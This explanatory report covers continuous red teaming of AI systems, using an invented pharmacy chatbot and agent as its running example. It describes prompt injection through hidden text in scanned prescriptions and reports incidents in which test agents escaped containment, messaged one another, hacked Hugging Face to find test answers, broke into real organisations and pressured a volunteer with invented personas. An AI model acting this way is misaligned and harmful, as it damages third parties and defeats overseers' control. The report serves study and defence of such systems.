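# Continuous AI red teaming: domain experts, automated attackers, many languages, and whether testing before launch predicts failures after it

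## What continuous red teaming is and how it differs from a single test

Red teaming means attacking or misusing a system, with its owner's consent, to find out how it fails. In AI, the target may be a model alone or a whole product, which includes the model, its operator's written instructions, the filters around it and the tools it can call. Continuous red teaming repeats this process on a schedule and after every relevant change to the target, using the findings for repairs and later tests.

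Two very common attacks are jailbreaks and prompt injections. A jailbreak is an input that gets a model to produce what its developer trained it to refuse. A prompt injection is a set of instructions hidden in material the system reads, such as an incoming email, and is meant to make the system serve the attacker instead of the user. Besides playing attackers, Microsoft's red team plays ordinary users who run into failures by accident. In *Lessons From Red Teaming 100 Generative AI Products*, Bullwinkel, Minnich and colleagues (2025) write that harmful output is probably worse when it reaches someone who never asked for it.

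Definitions of red teaming differ on who does it and whether it includes fixing the flaws it finds. The US executive order on AI of October 2023, quoted in *Red-Teaming in the Public Interest* (Singh, Blili-Hamelin and colleagues), defined it as a structured effort to find flaws and vulnerabilities, often in a controlled environment and together with the developers. *AI Red Teaming*, from the US cybersecurity agency CISA, defines it as third-party evaluation that forms one part of testing and validating software. Read strictly, that would exclude the AI companies' in-house teams, which still do much of the testing, according to Business Standard's *As AI scrutiny grows, tech companies strengthen internal safety evaluations*. *Red Teaming Language Models to Reduce Harms* (Ganguli, Lovitt and colleagues, 2022) defines it as probing a model for harmful outputs and then updating the model. Continuous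 red teaming needs that update, whoever makes it. At Microsoft, the red team only identifies risks and the product teams mitigate them, so the red team has to pass on its findings before anything improves.

### Benchmarks, monitoring, penetration tests and bug bounties

A benchmark is a fixed set of test inputs with a fixed scoring method, so anyone can use it to compare models. One example is Toxigen, a dataset for measuring toxic language. At Microsoft, partner teams run such tests and the red team does not, because, according to Bullwinkel and colleagues, benchmarks cover harms that somebody has already defined. When the red team connected a language model to speech software to see whether the combination could run a spoken scam from end to end, by contrast, it had to work out what the harm would look like while testing for it.

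Static tests and human red teaming can give different results for the same safeguard. Anthropic researchers had earlier found that a prompt full of examples of helpful, honest and harmless behaviour worked well on static tests. But when Ganguli and colleagues had people attack the models, the prompted ones were not significantly harder to break than those without the prompt.

Production monitoring is any type of measurement done once a system is at least partly in operation, according to *Challenges to the Monitoring of Deployed AI Systems* (Rao, Keller and colleagues, 2026), a publication of the US standards institute NIST. OpenAI, for example, monitors its frontier models in most internal and external settings, including every internal deployment that uses tools (*Managing frontier AI risk*, 2026). Monitoring can detect failures that no tester imagined, but only after they have happened.

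A penetration test is an attempt to break into a computer system, usually through known kinds of software flaw. Microsoft's red team found such a flaw in a video-processing product that uses AI. An outdated component, which was separate from the AI model, allowed a malicious file to reach internal resources. The service's owners updated the component and isolated it from the network. Bullwinkel and colleagues want AI red teams to look for such flaws because attacks on the whole product often work better than attacks on the model alone.

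A bug bounty pays outsiders for the flaws they report. Google and Facebook had made such programmes standard practice by the early 2010s, according to Singh and colleagues. *AI security company Gray Swan relaunches its red teaming contest* (Kahn, 2026) describes a similar scheme, a competition with $300,000 in prize money for people who find ways to jailbreak models from leading AI companies. This gives a model's owner many attackers, but they choose where to look and may not report dull failures that win no prize.

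### From war games to language models

*Red Teaming AI Red Teaming* (Majumdar, Pendleton and Gupta, 2025) traces the name to a table-top war game that the Prussian army played in the early nineteenth century, with blue pieces for Prussia and red for its opponent. In the Cold War simulations of the RAND Corporation, a US think tank, red stood for the Soviet Union. Computer security took up the idea in the 1980s, when the National Security Agency had independent evaluators attack classified systems. After the intelligence failures around September 2001 and the Iraq war, the US Army began teaching officers a form of red teaming that requires no break-in, in which they challenge the assumptions behind a plan.

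Two studies from 2022 mark the start of red teaming for language models, though their rates are too old to serve as estimates for current systems. In *Red Teaming Language Models with Language Models*, Perez, Huang and colleagues (2022) had one model write questions, a 280-billion-parameter chatbot answer them, and a smaller classifier mark the offensive replies. The question-writer was a precursor of today's automated attacker, a program that writes attacks, sees the target's response and tries again. The classifier was the judge, the person or model that decides whether a response counts as a failure. Of half a million questions, 18,444 (3.7%) drew offensive replies. When the researchers trained the question-writer to provoke such replies, the figure passed 40%, but 78% of the questions then contained the same word. Both figures are attack success rates, meaning the share of attacks judged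 successful under a stated number of tries and a stated definition of success. This rate depends on the attacker as much as on the target, which is why it differed so much here even though the chatbot and judge were the same.

Ganguli and colleagues at Anthropic had 324 crowdworkers in the United States make 38,961 attacks on models of three sizes and four types. At each turn of a conversation, the worker saw two replies and picked the more harmful one, then rated the attack from 0 to 4 at the end. Models trained by reinforcement learning on human preferences were harder to attack at larger sizes, while the other types showed no such trend. Models that generated sixteen replies and kept the least harmful ones were the hardest to attack at any size, although they tended to do this by being evasive. About 50 workers made roughly 80% of the attacks, so the data reflects the habits of a small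 group.

The developers also used the workers' choices between replies to train the scoring model that the two strongest safeguards relied on. This was already one cycle of a continuous process: people attacked a model, the developers used the attacks to build repairs, and people attacked the repaired models.

### Why a result goes stale

Perez and colleagues wrote that if no test case draws out harmful behaviour, that is evidence of low risk on the distribution of cases tested. The result can therefore become outdated if the system changes or if people start giving it different kinds of input.

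The system may change without its operator's knowledge. *AI Assurance* (2026), a paper on testing AI in companies, describes a product that passes a test one day and fails it the next because the provider quietly updated the underlying model, though nobody touched the code. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) lists new tools and edited instructions as other sources of change. A better model is not always safer. Bullwinkel and colleagues point out that a small model may be immune to instructions in some unusual encoding because it cannot read them, and that immunity is lost when a more capable model replaces it. Mitigations can also introduce new weaknesses.

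Users in production also behave differently from what the developers assumed, and find uses that nobody planned. Attackers learn, and according to *SoK* (2026), a review of AI agent security, they already use generative models to search for jailbreaks and ways to misuse tools. News can also make a sound answer dangerous, even when the software and the wording of the question haven't changed. For example, an answer may recommend a medicine that has since been recalled.

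Repeating a test addresses all of this, at least in principle. But if the test was unlike real use to begin with, running it every month only gives more recent results with the same flaw. Rao and colleagues note that evaluations before release take place mostly in controlled environments that cannot reproduce real-world dynamics. They also list the best interval for monitoring as an open question.

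### The loop

A continuous programme repeats seven steps: gather threats, choose tests, attack, grade, fix, retest, and watch real use, which supplies the next threats. Recent guides recommend similar processes. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* ends its process with a regression suite, a stored set of past failures that every new version must be tested against before release. *AGENTSAFE* (2025), a framework for governing AI agents, feeds records from live operation into the process alongside the red team's findings. *A Systematic Review of Algorithmic Red Teaming Methodologies* (2026) lists NIST's risk framework and the EU AI Act among the standards that call for continuous, documented testing. After its agents broke out of a test and attacked the AI company Hugging Face in July 2026, OpenAI began, by its own account, testing its training environment by having teams of its strongest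 models continuously try to escape containment.

The following example and its numbers are invented. A pharmacy chain runs a chatbot that answers questions about opening hours, repeat prescriptions and over-the-counter medicines. An outside provider supplies the model, and the chain has written the instructions, added a filter and connected a tool that looks up product leaflets.

The team starts with ordinary complaints and threat intelligence, which is collected and checked evidence of how real people misuse or attack systems. Pharmacists report that parents have been coming in with odd ideas about dosage since a manufacturer recalled a children's fever syrup. A security bulletin describes hidden instructions in uploaded images of prescriptions. The team has time for only one of these this month and picks the syrup, because a wrong dose could injure a small child and the recall has led hundreds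 of parents to use the chatbot. The images go on next month's list.

A pharmacist writes twenty conversations in the voice of a worried parent who asks about the recalled syrup and then about a substitute. She is the domain expert, a tester with professional knowledge of the field in which harm could occur. An automated attacker expands her twenty conversations into 400 variants and runs each one once against a copy of the chatbot that has no access to patient records. None of the parents means any harm, which makes the test harder to design; one practitioner told Singh and colleagues that "nobody knows how to red-team for normal users". The length of the conversations also matters, because the chatbot's first reply in the pharmacy's test is nearly always fine. Anthropic argued in November 2026, as Business Standard reported, that single-prompt tests and refusal rates may not reveal how a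 model behaves in real situations.

The pharmacist writes down what counts as a failure before anyone looks at the results. The chatbot fails if it gives a dose without asking the child's age and weight, or if it applies the old syrup's dose to a product of a different strength. A judge model marks all 400 conversations. Bullwinkel and colleagues found model judges less reliable in specialised fields such as medicine, so the pharmacist reads every conversation marked as a failure and a sample of the rest. She confirms 24 failures, an attack success rate of 6% with one try per conversation.

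The failures happened because the tool was returning last year's leaflets and the chatbot was reusing doses from earlier in the conversation. The engineers update the leaflets and rewrite the instructions so that a change of product triggers a new lookup. Then they rerun the 24 failures, along with new variants they have not seen and a few hundred everyday questions, to check that the chatbot doesn't now send people with ordinary headaches to the pharmacist. They add the 24 failures to the regression suite. After release, pharmacists read a weekly sample of real conversations. Five weeks later the provider replaces the model, the team runs the suite the same day, and four of the old failures come back. The weekly sample also shows that some parents photograph the bottle instead of typing its name, which nobody had tested.

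### What repetition cannot reach

The pharmacy's team tested the leaflet tool and the instructions along with the model. Majumdar and colleagues argue that most AI red teaming doesn't cover even that much. They say red teaming began as critical thinking about a whole undertaking and has narrowed to looking for flaws in existing models. In their view, many failures come from the way models, users and organisations interact, or from decisions made long before anyone wrote code. They would keep model testing as the "micro" level and add a "macro" level with seven stages: inception, design, data, development, deployment, maintenance and retirement. At inception, the red team would ask whether the problem needs AI at all. During maintenance, it would check whether anybody is watching for slow decline. At retirement, it would ask what happens to the stored data and to the people who had come to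 depend on the system. Findings at each level should redirect the work at the other.

*What Does AI Red Teaming Actually Mean*, from CSET, a policy research centre at Georgetown University, reports the view that attacking a model through prompts is closer to stress testing than to red teaming as security professionals know it. Feffer, Sinha and their co-authors wrote in *Red-Teaming for Generative AI* (2024) that presenting red teaming as a cure for every possible risk verges on "security theater".

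The criticism that red teams look only at models does not apply to all of them. By October 2024 Microsoft's team had carried out more than 80 operations on over 100 products, many of them full applications, and in one operation it combined several weaknesses in an application to extract private user data. Majumdar and colleagues also base their argument on history and systems theory rather than on a count of failures that narrower testing missed, and they concede that methods from computer security may not carry over to systems that behave probabilistically. If red teaming extends from the decision to build a product to the destruction of its data, as they propose, it also becomes hard to distinguish from risk management in general, and hard to tell whether a company has done it.

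Continuous red teaming meets part of Majumdar and colleagues' criticism. They ask for ongoing monitoring for drift in behaviour, and want organisations to track each finding, fix it and verify that the fix has caused no new problem. Without that, they say, red teaming is only a performance. Retesting the whole product after each change covers much of what they want under deployment and maintenance. But running prompts against a bare model every month still tests only the model, and continuous testing starts after the system exists and its owner has settled its purpose.

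Suppose the pharmacy chain dismissed its night pharmacists when it launched the chatbot. At two in the morning, the chatbot correctly tells a parent to speak to a pharmacist, but none is on duty. The chatbot still passes every test in the suite. The weekly sample might reveal the problem if someone checked what parents did after the conversation, but fixing it is up to whoever decides on staffing, and a red team that reports to the chatbot's product manager has no authority over that.

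## Planning the work: scope, frequency and containment

A red team can test only a small part of what could go wrong, so its plan starts with a threat model. This is a written list of who might cause harm through the system, what access they have, what they are after and what harm would follow. Each entry should be specific enough to turn into a test. For example, a tester who reads "a customer asks for somebody else's repeat prescriptions" knows which account to open, what to ask for and what would count as a failure, but "hackers may abuse the chatbot" is too vague to test.

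The pharmacy chain's chatbot only answers questions, so four entries cover most of its risks. The worried parent wants to know what dose to give, and a wrong answer could injure the child. A teenager claims to be a nurse to get advice the chatbot would otherwise refuse to give, and could poison himself. A man who knows his former partner's name and date of birth wants to find out what medication she takes, which would breach her privacy and might put her in danger. A prankster wants a screenshot of the chatbot insulting someone, which would embarrass the chain.

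The team ranks the parent first, as before, and the prankster last. Nobody on the list wants help with a biological weapon. The chain leaves that risk to the model's provider, which is better placed to test for it, and records that decision.

### A threat model for an agent

An agent needs a longer list because it acts on what it reads. Suppose the chain builds one that reads emailed prescriptions, orders stock from wholesalers and writes to customers. *SoK* describes five kinds of attacker who target such systems, and the first five rows below apply them to the pharmacy.

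| Who | Access | Aim | Harm |
|---|---|---|---|
| A customer | Writes to the agent | Get a medicine without a prescription | Injury, illegal supply |
| The author of a document the agent reads | Hides instructions in a scanned prescription | Have other customers' records sent to him | Loss of privacy |
| The supplier of a plug-in or data source | Code or leaflets that the agent loads | Gain lasting control | Wrong doses or theft at every branch |
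| An employee | Instructions, passwords and logs | Hide the theft of stock | Missing medicines |
| An intruder at a wholesaler | Messages that the agent trusts | Redirect payments | Fraud |
| Nobody outside: the agent itself | Every tool it holds | Finish its task | Orders, messages or break-ins that nobody asked for |

The last row reflects *Key Practices for Incident Readiness and Response in Super Intelligence Training* (2026), voluntary guidance from the US agencies NIST, NSA and CISA. It defines a "control incident" as an agent taking significant actions that nobody instructed and that break its operator's limits. Harm from a prompt injection falls outside this definition because an attacker gave the instruction. A plan that covers only control incidents would therefore leave out the scanned prescription in the second row.

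*SoK* also recommends drawing each attack as a chain of causes. In the pharmacy's case, a scanned prescription carries hidden text, the agent reads it, the agent calls its email tool, and the records leave the company. The team can test each link separately. If the email tool refuses any address that isn't already on file, the attack fails even when the model follows the hidden text. *SoK* treats the model's output as untrusted and checks it before anything runs, so the email tool is a better place for the block than the model's instructions.

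Some of the attackers' goals in *SoK* cause damage directly, such as stealing data or running up bills. Others, such as gaining extra privileges, mainly make further attacks possible. A test in which the agent obtains an administrator's password should count as a failure even if nothing else happens, because the next attacker could use that password to go further.

### A schedule in layers

Running every test after every change would cost too much, so a sensible schedule has layers, with cheap tests running constantly and expensive ones running when the system has changed enough to justify them. There seem to be no public figures for each layer's cost, so the table uses invented ones for the pharmacy's chatbot, assuming sixty changes and two major releases a year.

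| Layer | When it runs | What happens | Staff time per run | Staff time per year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stored tests | At every change | The regression suite and a few hundred everyday questions | 30 minutes | 30 hours |
| Automated attacks | Every week | 400 new conversations | 4 hours | 208 hours |
| Expert campaign | At major releases | Two pharmacists and a security tester spend two weeks looking for new kinds of failure | 240 hours | 480 hours |

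Most of the cost of the automated layer is a pharmacist's time spent reading what the judge flags. If the team attacked every day and read the results with the same care, the work would take 1,460 hours a year, most of a full-time job. Daily attacks make sense once the judge is good enough for the pharmacist to read only a sample. For an agent that works for hours on each task, computing may cost more than staff time.

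The size of a change should decide which layers it triggers. After editing the chatbot's instructions or changing a filter threshold, the team should run the stored tests. After adding a new model, data source or language, it should also run the automated attacks the same day. The team should bring in experts early if the system gains the power to spend money, contact people or read records it could not read before, even if the engineers consider the release minor. A product recall or a credible report of a new attack should also trigger a test. The pharmacy also runs the stored tests every night to catch unannounced updates by the provider, and someone reviews the results only if one has changed.

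### How long a flaw stays hidden

A simple formula shows what a schedule achieves. Suppose tests come every T days, and each one finds a given flaw with probability d. A flaw that appears at a random moment waits T/2 days, on average, for the next test. It takes 1/d tests on average to find it, so after the first test there are on average 1/d − 1 further intervals of T days each. The average time undetected is therefore:

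T/2 + T(1/d − 1) = T(1/d − 1/2)

If each test has a 50% chance of finding a flaw (d = 0.5), the flaw stays undetected for an average of 135 days under quarterly tests and 10.5 days under weekly ones. Under the quarterly schedule, one flaw in four survives two tests and lasts more than 180 days. If a change introduces a flaw, testing at the moment of the change removes the wait for the first test, which lowers the average to 90 days under the quarterly schedule and 7 days under the weekly one.

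The formula assumes that flaws appear at random times and remain until a test finds them, that d stays the same, and that each test is independent of the last. It also leaves out repair time. Independence is the weakest assumption, because a stored test that missed a flaw last week will usually miss it again this week.

A weekly scan and an expert campaign also have different values of d, which depend on the flaw. The scan tries only the kinds of attack its authors thought of, and its judge marks only the kinds of failure described to it. For a lightly reworded version of a known jailbreak, d might be 0.9, and the scan would find it in about four days. For a chatbot that applies one syrup's dose to another, d might be 0.05 before anyone has thought of that failure. The weekly scan would then take 136.5 days on average to find it, slightly longer than a quarterly campaign would take if pharmacists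 had an even chance of noticing it each time.

Averaging d over different flaws hides this problem. If half the flaws have a d of 0.9 and the other half 0.1, the average is 0.5, but weekly tests leave a flaw undetected for about 35 days on average, compared with 10.5 days if every flaw had a d of 0.5. The hard-to-detect flaws account for nearly all the delay, so a team that already scans every week may gain more from improving the test than from running it daily.

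If no test uses the route through which harm occurs, d is zero and the flaw can last indefinitely. Anthropic's classifiers, which are meant to stop its models from helping anyone build a biological weapon, did not run on contractors' conversations from May 2025 until April 2026, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off*. Daily tests of the public product would not have revealed this. A harmless message designed to trigger the classifiers, sent daily through every route into the model, probably would have, at almost no cost.

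### What the law requires

Laws on frontier AI, meaning the most capable models, contain duties to test, report and undergo audits, and a company can meet one of these without the others. The clearest duty to test is in Article 55 of the EU AI Act, as adopted in 2024. It requires providers of general-purpose models with systemic risk to evaluate them and to carry out and document adversarial testing, but it sets no interval. The code of practice of July 2025, which companies may follow to show that they comply, comes closer to a schedule, with a full risk assessment before release and lighter evaluations at trigger points that the company defines, for instance by elapsed time or computing power used in training.

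The American state laws mainly cover publishing and reporting. California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, requires frontier developers to publish a safety framework and to report critical safety incidents within 15 days, according to The Paypers' *New York RAISE Act*. Illinois' SB 315, which takes effect at the start of 2027, has similar requirements and adds independent compliance audits. These audits can establish whether a company followed the law and its own framework, but compliance doesn't show that the company's tests were good.

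New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect on 1 January 2027, comes closest of the three to requiring repetition. It covers models trained with more than 10^26 computing operations, and its heavier duties apply to developers with annual revenue above $500 million. These large developers must review their safety framework at least once a year. Every three months they must also send the state a summary of their assessment of catastrophic risk from using their models internally, as Infobae's *Nueva York exigirá a OpenAI y Anthropic informar en 72 horas* (2026) explains. By the time they release a new or substantially modified model, they must publish a report that includes the results of their risk assessments. This in effect requires them to carry out assessments, but they do so under a framework they write themselves.

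New York requires developers to report a critical safety incident within 72 hours, or within 24 if it poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury. According to Infobae, the 72 hours begin when the company determines that an incident has occurred, or learns facts that make this reasonable to believe. The detection time calculated in the previous section comes before that, so a company that tests rarely may take 135 days to notice a flaw and still report on time.

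These duties probably do not apply to the pharmacy chain. Buying an ordinary AI application does not automatically make a business a developer under the act, as National Law Review's *New York RAISE Act* points out. The chain may have duties under medical or privacy law, but it can largely set its own testing schedule.

### When the test itself does harm

Red teaming an agent often means giving a capable system a hostile task and switching off some of its safeguards to see what it can do. In July 2026 OpenAI, Anthropic and the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests new models, each discovered that agents being tested had acted against real organisations or people.

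OpenAI was measuring how well its models could break into software. The test machines had no direct internet access, but they could reach an internal service that supplied software packages, which did have access. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) describes how agents found previously unknown flaws in the service, used it to leave one another messages and reach the internet, and then broke into Hugging Face to look for answers to the test. Many of the tasks may have been impossible. Of the 898 tasks, 198 had never been solved by any OpenAI model, and these made up 93% of the tasks that the agents discussed with one another.

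OpenAI had monitors that read a model's written reasoning for signs of trouble, but it was not running them on this evaluation. It estimates that its current monitors would have alerted security staff more than a day before the break-in. This estimate may be too optimistic, because before making it OpenAI had used what it learned from the incident to improve its monitoring.

Warnings had also appeared in late May, when one team saw agents leaving messages and reaching the internet. After the package service crashed on 4 July, security staff removed exposed passwords and rebuilt it, and the evaluations resumed. By 8 July the agents had escaped containment again. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) describes this as a failure to act on several warning signs. The outside review by the research organisations METR and Redwood Research covered only 7 to 13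 July, according to Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026), so the public account of May and June comes largely from OpenAI's own investigation.

OpenAI began stopping the evaluation on 19 July. It later isolated the model responsible, paused reinforcement learning on its latest models intended for release, and delayed its largest planned training run.

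Its disclosure led Anthropic to search its own records. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) reports that six of 141,006 test runs led to break-ins at three organisations. The company and its testing partner, Irregular, had misunderstood each other about the set-up. The models were told they had no internet access, but the machines were online. In four runs, the fictional target had the same name as a real company's website, and the model took passwords and reached several hundred rows of real data. In another, a model published a malicious software package that ran on 15 real systems. In the sixth, the model stopped when it concluded that its target was real, but it had already broken in.

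The earliest of these incidents had gone undetected for about three months, as the office of Rep. Casar, a member of the US Congress, pointed out in a letter. Anthropic had generally reviewed only a sample of transcripts after the fact. Sampling is a poor way to find six runs in 141,006. A random sample of 1% would have had about a 6% chance of including any of them, and a sample of 10% about a 47% chance.

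Anthropic stopped all its cyber evaluations on 23 July, the day it began the review. It also paused its riskier training environments for several weeks. By the end of August it had resumed internal and external evaluations with new controls, but some of the training environments remained closed, according to Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026).

AISI deliberately connected its tests to the internet. Its *Incident Report* explains that the testers wanted to measure what a model could do with a real attacker's resources, and that they had also switched off the developers' filters against cyber misuse. In 10 of 122 runs, agents took a total of 19 actions against real people and organisations. Nine of those 10 runs used Anthropic's Mythos 5, and they made up about one in five of all runs with that model. In the worst case, an agent invented several people to press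 a volunteer into accepting malicious code for a public software project, but the volunteer refused.

A mistake in some of the instructions led the agent to believe it could not solve the task within the rules, although agents also misbehaved in runs without that mistake. AISI noticed because its general security monitoring flagged unusual traffic. Within an hour, AISI had stopped every run of the evaluation. It also cut off internal access to the most capable models.

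### Containing the next test

A tester needs a barrier that still holds when the model ignores instructions about what it must leave alone. Anthropic suggested in July that a prompt stating which systems were in scope would probably have kept its models off the internet, but follow-up experiments on the AISI incident make such prompts harder to rely on. In replays from one point in the transcript, Mythos 5 began the attack 83% of the time, compared with 0–13% for three other models, according to Kumari in *Anthropic's Mythos 5 ignored risks, targeted real GitHub project in test*. AISI also edited the summary of earlier events to make clear that the target was a real person with no connection to the test, and the attack rate did not fall, The Indian Express reports in *UK’s AI safety institute finds Mythos 5 kept targeting real people*. These replays started with a model that had already gone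 astray, so they don't show that clear limits at the outset are useless.

Anthropic now asks outside testers who use its unreleased models with reduced cyber safeguards to run cyber tests, by default, in a sealed environment without internet access, and to check that it is sealed before every evaluation. Before the real test, they should have the model try to escape under close supervision, ideally inside a second sealed environment. They should also confirm that the task has a solution, because agents given an impossible task tend to look for a solution outside the environment. The prompt should state the limits as orders ("do not access the internet") instead of claims about the environment, which may be false. During the run, a monitor that has been given the limits should end the test if the model crosses them.

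The US agencies' guidance has much in common with this. *Federal agencies recommend cyber controls, independent testing for frontier AI systems* (Johnson, 2026) calls it the federal government's most detailed advice on securing such environments. The agencies want operators to record near-misses as well as incidents, and to have shutdown policies that also cover monitor failures. They also want operators to verify that every containment layer works before restarting agents, according to The Vanguard USA's *NIST, NSA, CISA issue voluntary SI incident practices*. At OpenAI, this would have meant looking for other ways out of the rebuilt package service before the evaluations resumed in July.

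Tests that don't measure hacking ability can also need containment. Associated Press' *A Timeline of Developments in AI Safety* (2026) recounts that, also in July, an Anthropic model sent a false tip about an unsolved murder to a Philadelphia police site while making up and carrying out example tasks on randomly chosen web pages. The site marked the tip as spam. The pharmacy's stock agent could do similar damage if the team tested it with a live wholesaler account and real customers' addresses. The team therefore gives the test copy an imitation wholesaler, invented customers and an email tool that delivers only to the testers, and keeps the real passwords on another network.

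Sealing the test makes it less realistic, because an imitation wholesaler never sends a late delivery notice or a badly scanned invoice unless someone thinks to add one. AISI had opened its test to the internet to make it realistic, and had judged the risk acceptable with earlier models. It now plans to allow only specific connections and to require a justification each time for internet access. The pharmacy can make a similar compromise by copying a month of real messages into the test, with the names removed, and leaving the agent no way to reply to the senders.

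## Choosing and using domain experts

The expert campaigns take more hours in the pharmacy's schedule than any other layer, which is justified only if the pharmacists notice problems that the rest of the team would miss. Suppose a customer tells the chatbot that she takes warfarin, a drug that slows blood clotting, and four messages later asks what to take for a sore knee. The chatbot recommends ibuprofen, gives the usual dose and reminds her to take it with food. An engineer would probably pass this answer because it is clear and the dose matches the leaflet, but a pharmacist would fail it because the two drugs together can cause serious bleeding.

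If the danger is deliberate misuse, the expert instead judges whether an answer gives a criminal anything he doesn't already have. In both cases, the expert can also say how bad each failure would be, and therefore which one the engineers should fix first.

### What clinicians found in ChatGPT

Chang, Farah and colleagues (2025), in *Red teaming ChatGPT in medicine to yield real-world insights on model behavior*, brought 80 clinicians, students and technical professionals to a workshop, with at least one clinician and one computer specialist at every table. The participants wrote prompts that a doctor might plausibly use, such as requests for a treatment plan, a summary of a patient's notes or the right billing codes. The organisers asked them to leave out commands that nobody would give in real care. Four versions of ChatGPT then answered each of the 376 prompts once.

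An answer counted as inappropriate if it could harm a patient, exposed private information, contained a factual error or showed bias. By that standard, 20.1% of the 1,504 answers were inappropriate, and about half of those contained factual errors. The rate was 25.8% for GPT-3.5, 16.5% for GPT-4, 17.8% for GPT-4 with internet access and 20.4% for GPT-4o, the newest of the four. These models date from 2023 and 2024, so their rates can't be used to estimate those of current models.

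Newer versions also got some prompts wrong that the oldest had got right. Of the 279 prompts that GPT-3.5 answered acceptably, 81 (29%) were failed by at least one later version. (The paper gives 21.5% because it divides the 81 by all 376 prompts.) Some of these reversals may be due to chance, since each version answered each prompt only once. But a regression suite that holds only past failures would have missed all 81. The pharmacy should also store difficult questions that the chatbot answered well, and run them again when the provider replaces the model.

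Many of the wrong answers took time to recognise. One participant asked for advice on counselling a patient in pain and for three scientific references to support it. All three articles had appeared in the journals named, but none supported the advice. A tester who only looked up the titles would have accepted the answer. Another answer ruled out one type of heart attack because the patient's heart tracing lacked the usual sign, although that sign can take hours to appear.

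The models did worse when the mistake was built into the request. If someone asked them directly, they would advise against leaving a patient's health information in a public place. But when a participant asked GPT-4 for a letter containing a patient's diagnosis, to be left in the lobby of his workplace, it drafted the letter without a warning. Experts should therefore bring tasks from their daily work as well as exam questions.

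The people at each table first graded their own table's answers. Six medical students then regraded all the answers, with two students grading each one and a third settling disagreements. The students had access to a medical library, but a specialist might have caught errors they missed.

The study also can't show how much the clinicians added, because every table mixed medical and technical participants and there is no separate count of what each group found. Chang and colleagues did observe that medical participants contributed realistic and ethically difficult cases, while technical participants knew how to word a prompt to test a model's limits. For a direct comparison, pharmacists and experienced software testers would spend the same number of hours on the same chatbot, and a separate panel would count the distinct failures each group found. The pharmacy could run a small version of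 this in its next campaign to help decide how many of the 240 hours should go to pharmacists.

### Judging whether an answer would help an attacker

A medical expert mostly judges whether an answer is true and safe to follow. An expert on biological weapons or cyberattacks has to judge how much an answer adds to what the person could already do, because a true answer may be the dangerous one. A layperson may misjudge this, since an alarming answer may repeat a textbook and a dull practical tip may solve the problem that stops most people.

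An experiment can check such judgements. OpenAI's *Response to NIST Executive Order on AI* (2024) describes one in which biology experts and students worked on tasks related to creating biological threats. Half, chosen at random, could use the internet and other existing sources, and the other half could also use GPT-4. Outside biosecurity experts helped design the tasks. OpenAI found at most a mild benefit from GPT-4, too small to be conclusive. That finding is far too old to apply to current models, but the control group is still worth copying because testers need one to tell what the model added.

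Cyber misuse is harder to grade because defenders need the same knowledge as attackers. In *How to Red Team an AI Model for Cyber Misuse*, Oathout, Rodriguez and Masciangioli (2026) give the example of a port scan, which finds a network's open entry points. A security team runs one to close them, and a criminal runs the same scan to get in. Grading by topic would fail both requests or pass both, so they instead consider what the user would still have to supply after reading the answer. Someone given an explanation still has to write the code and find a target, while someone given working code only has to find a target.

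The three work for Scale AI, which sells this kind of testing to AI companies and governments. In September 2026, Scale ran 1,849 single-message prompts against six models, and a language model graded the responses. The worst model, an open-weight model that anyone can download, produced a violation on 44% of the prompts. Every closed model from a leading developer stayed below 16%, and the two best stayed below 1%. Oathout and colleagues recommend also testing a model as a coding agent and having cyber experts inspect what it builds, so these rates may understate what a patient attacker could get.

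Experts can also misjudge severity at first. In July 2025 the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) tested ChatGPT Agent, a product that can use websites on a person's behalf. OpenAI's *Working with US CAISI and UK AISI* (2025) reports that the testers found two security flaws and initially thought an attacker couldn't use them because of other protections. They then combined the flaws with an attack that hijacks the agent. The combined attack worked about half the time and could have let an attacker control the computer the agent was using and impersonate the user on websites. The CAISI team included specialists in both computer security and AI agents. A smaller team can get some of the same benefit by showing each seemingly harmless finding to someone from another field before closing it.

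### Recruiting and briefing

The best pharmacist for the campaign is one who still works at the counter, because she knows what worried parents ask and what they leave out. At least one expert should come from outside the chain. Outside evaluators can think of new ways to probe a system, according to NPR's *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe* (2026). An outsider also did not help write the chatbot's instructions.

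Finding such people gets harder as the list of risks grows. OpenAI told NIST in 2024 that no single organisation can easily hire top experts in every relevant field, and that it was useful to work with third parties who already employ them. For medicine, it has since built its own network of nearly 300 physicians and psychologists who have practised in 60 countries (OpenAI, *Strengthening ChatGPT's responses in sensitive conversations*, 2025). A company whose chatbot has customers in several countries needs some of that international experience, because medicines and emergency services differ between countries, and it needs native speakers of each language.

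Some questions require expertise from more than one profession. For example, whether to tell a teenager's mother what he asked about is partly an ethical question, and Chang and colleagues regretted having no clinical ethicist to review their answers. *Mitigating hallucinations in healthcare AI*, a review of healthcare studies, describes red teams that included bioethicists, clinicians, and computer scientists.

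The briefing should cover what the chatbot can do, who uses it and which harms the team considers most important. It should leave out past failures at first. A pharmacist who has just read about the fever syrup will look for more dosage mistakes, and the team already has an automated attacker for those. She can see the old failures after a day of testing.

### Access, sessions and records

The experts need the test copy of the chatbot and a way to see which leaflet it retrieved for each answer. Otherwise a pharmacist can tell that a dose is wrong but not whether the model misread the leaflet or the leaflet was out of date. Early access to ChatGPT Agent helped CAISI's testers understand how OpenAI had built it before they attacked the released version.

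Pairing the pharmacist with the security tester works well during sessions. The pharmacist supplies the situation, and the tester suggests ways to continue when the chatbot gives a safe first reply. Chang and colleagues gave participants invented patient notes so they could ask complicated questions without first making up a patient. The pharmacy can likewise invent a dozen customers, each with an age, a list of medicines and one fact that the customer mentions only in passing.

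Writing difficult cases is necessary because real ones are rare. OpenAI estimates that about 0.01% of ChatGPT messages show possible signs of psychosis or mania, so a clinician reading messages at random would go through about 10,000 to find one. OpenAI therefore also tests on conversations selected because they are likely to produce bad answers, and warns that the error rates on these don't represent ordinary use.

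For each suspected failure, the pair saves the full conversation, the model version, the instructions and any tool outputs. The pharmacist adds what she would have said instead, how much harm the answer could do, how sure she is and, most importantly, why she thinks the answer is wrong. Marking an answer "wrong" is enough to count a failure, but an engineer can do more with a reason such as "the user said in her second message that she takes warfarin". The pair should also rerun the conversation a few times, because a mistake that appears once in ten tries needs a different test from one that appears every time.

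### Pay and distressing material

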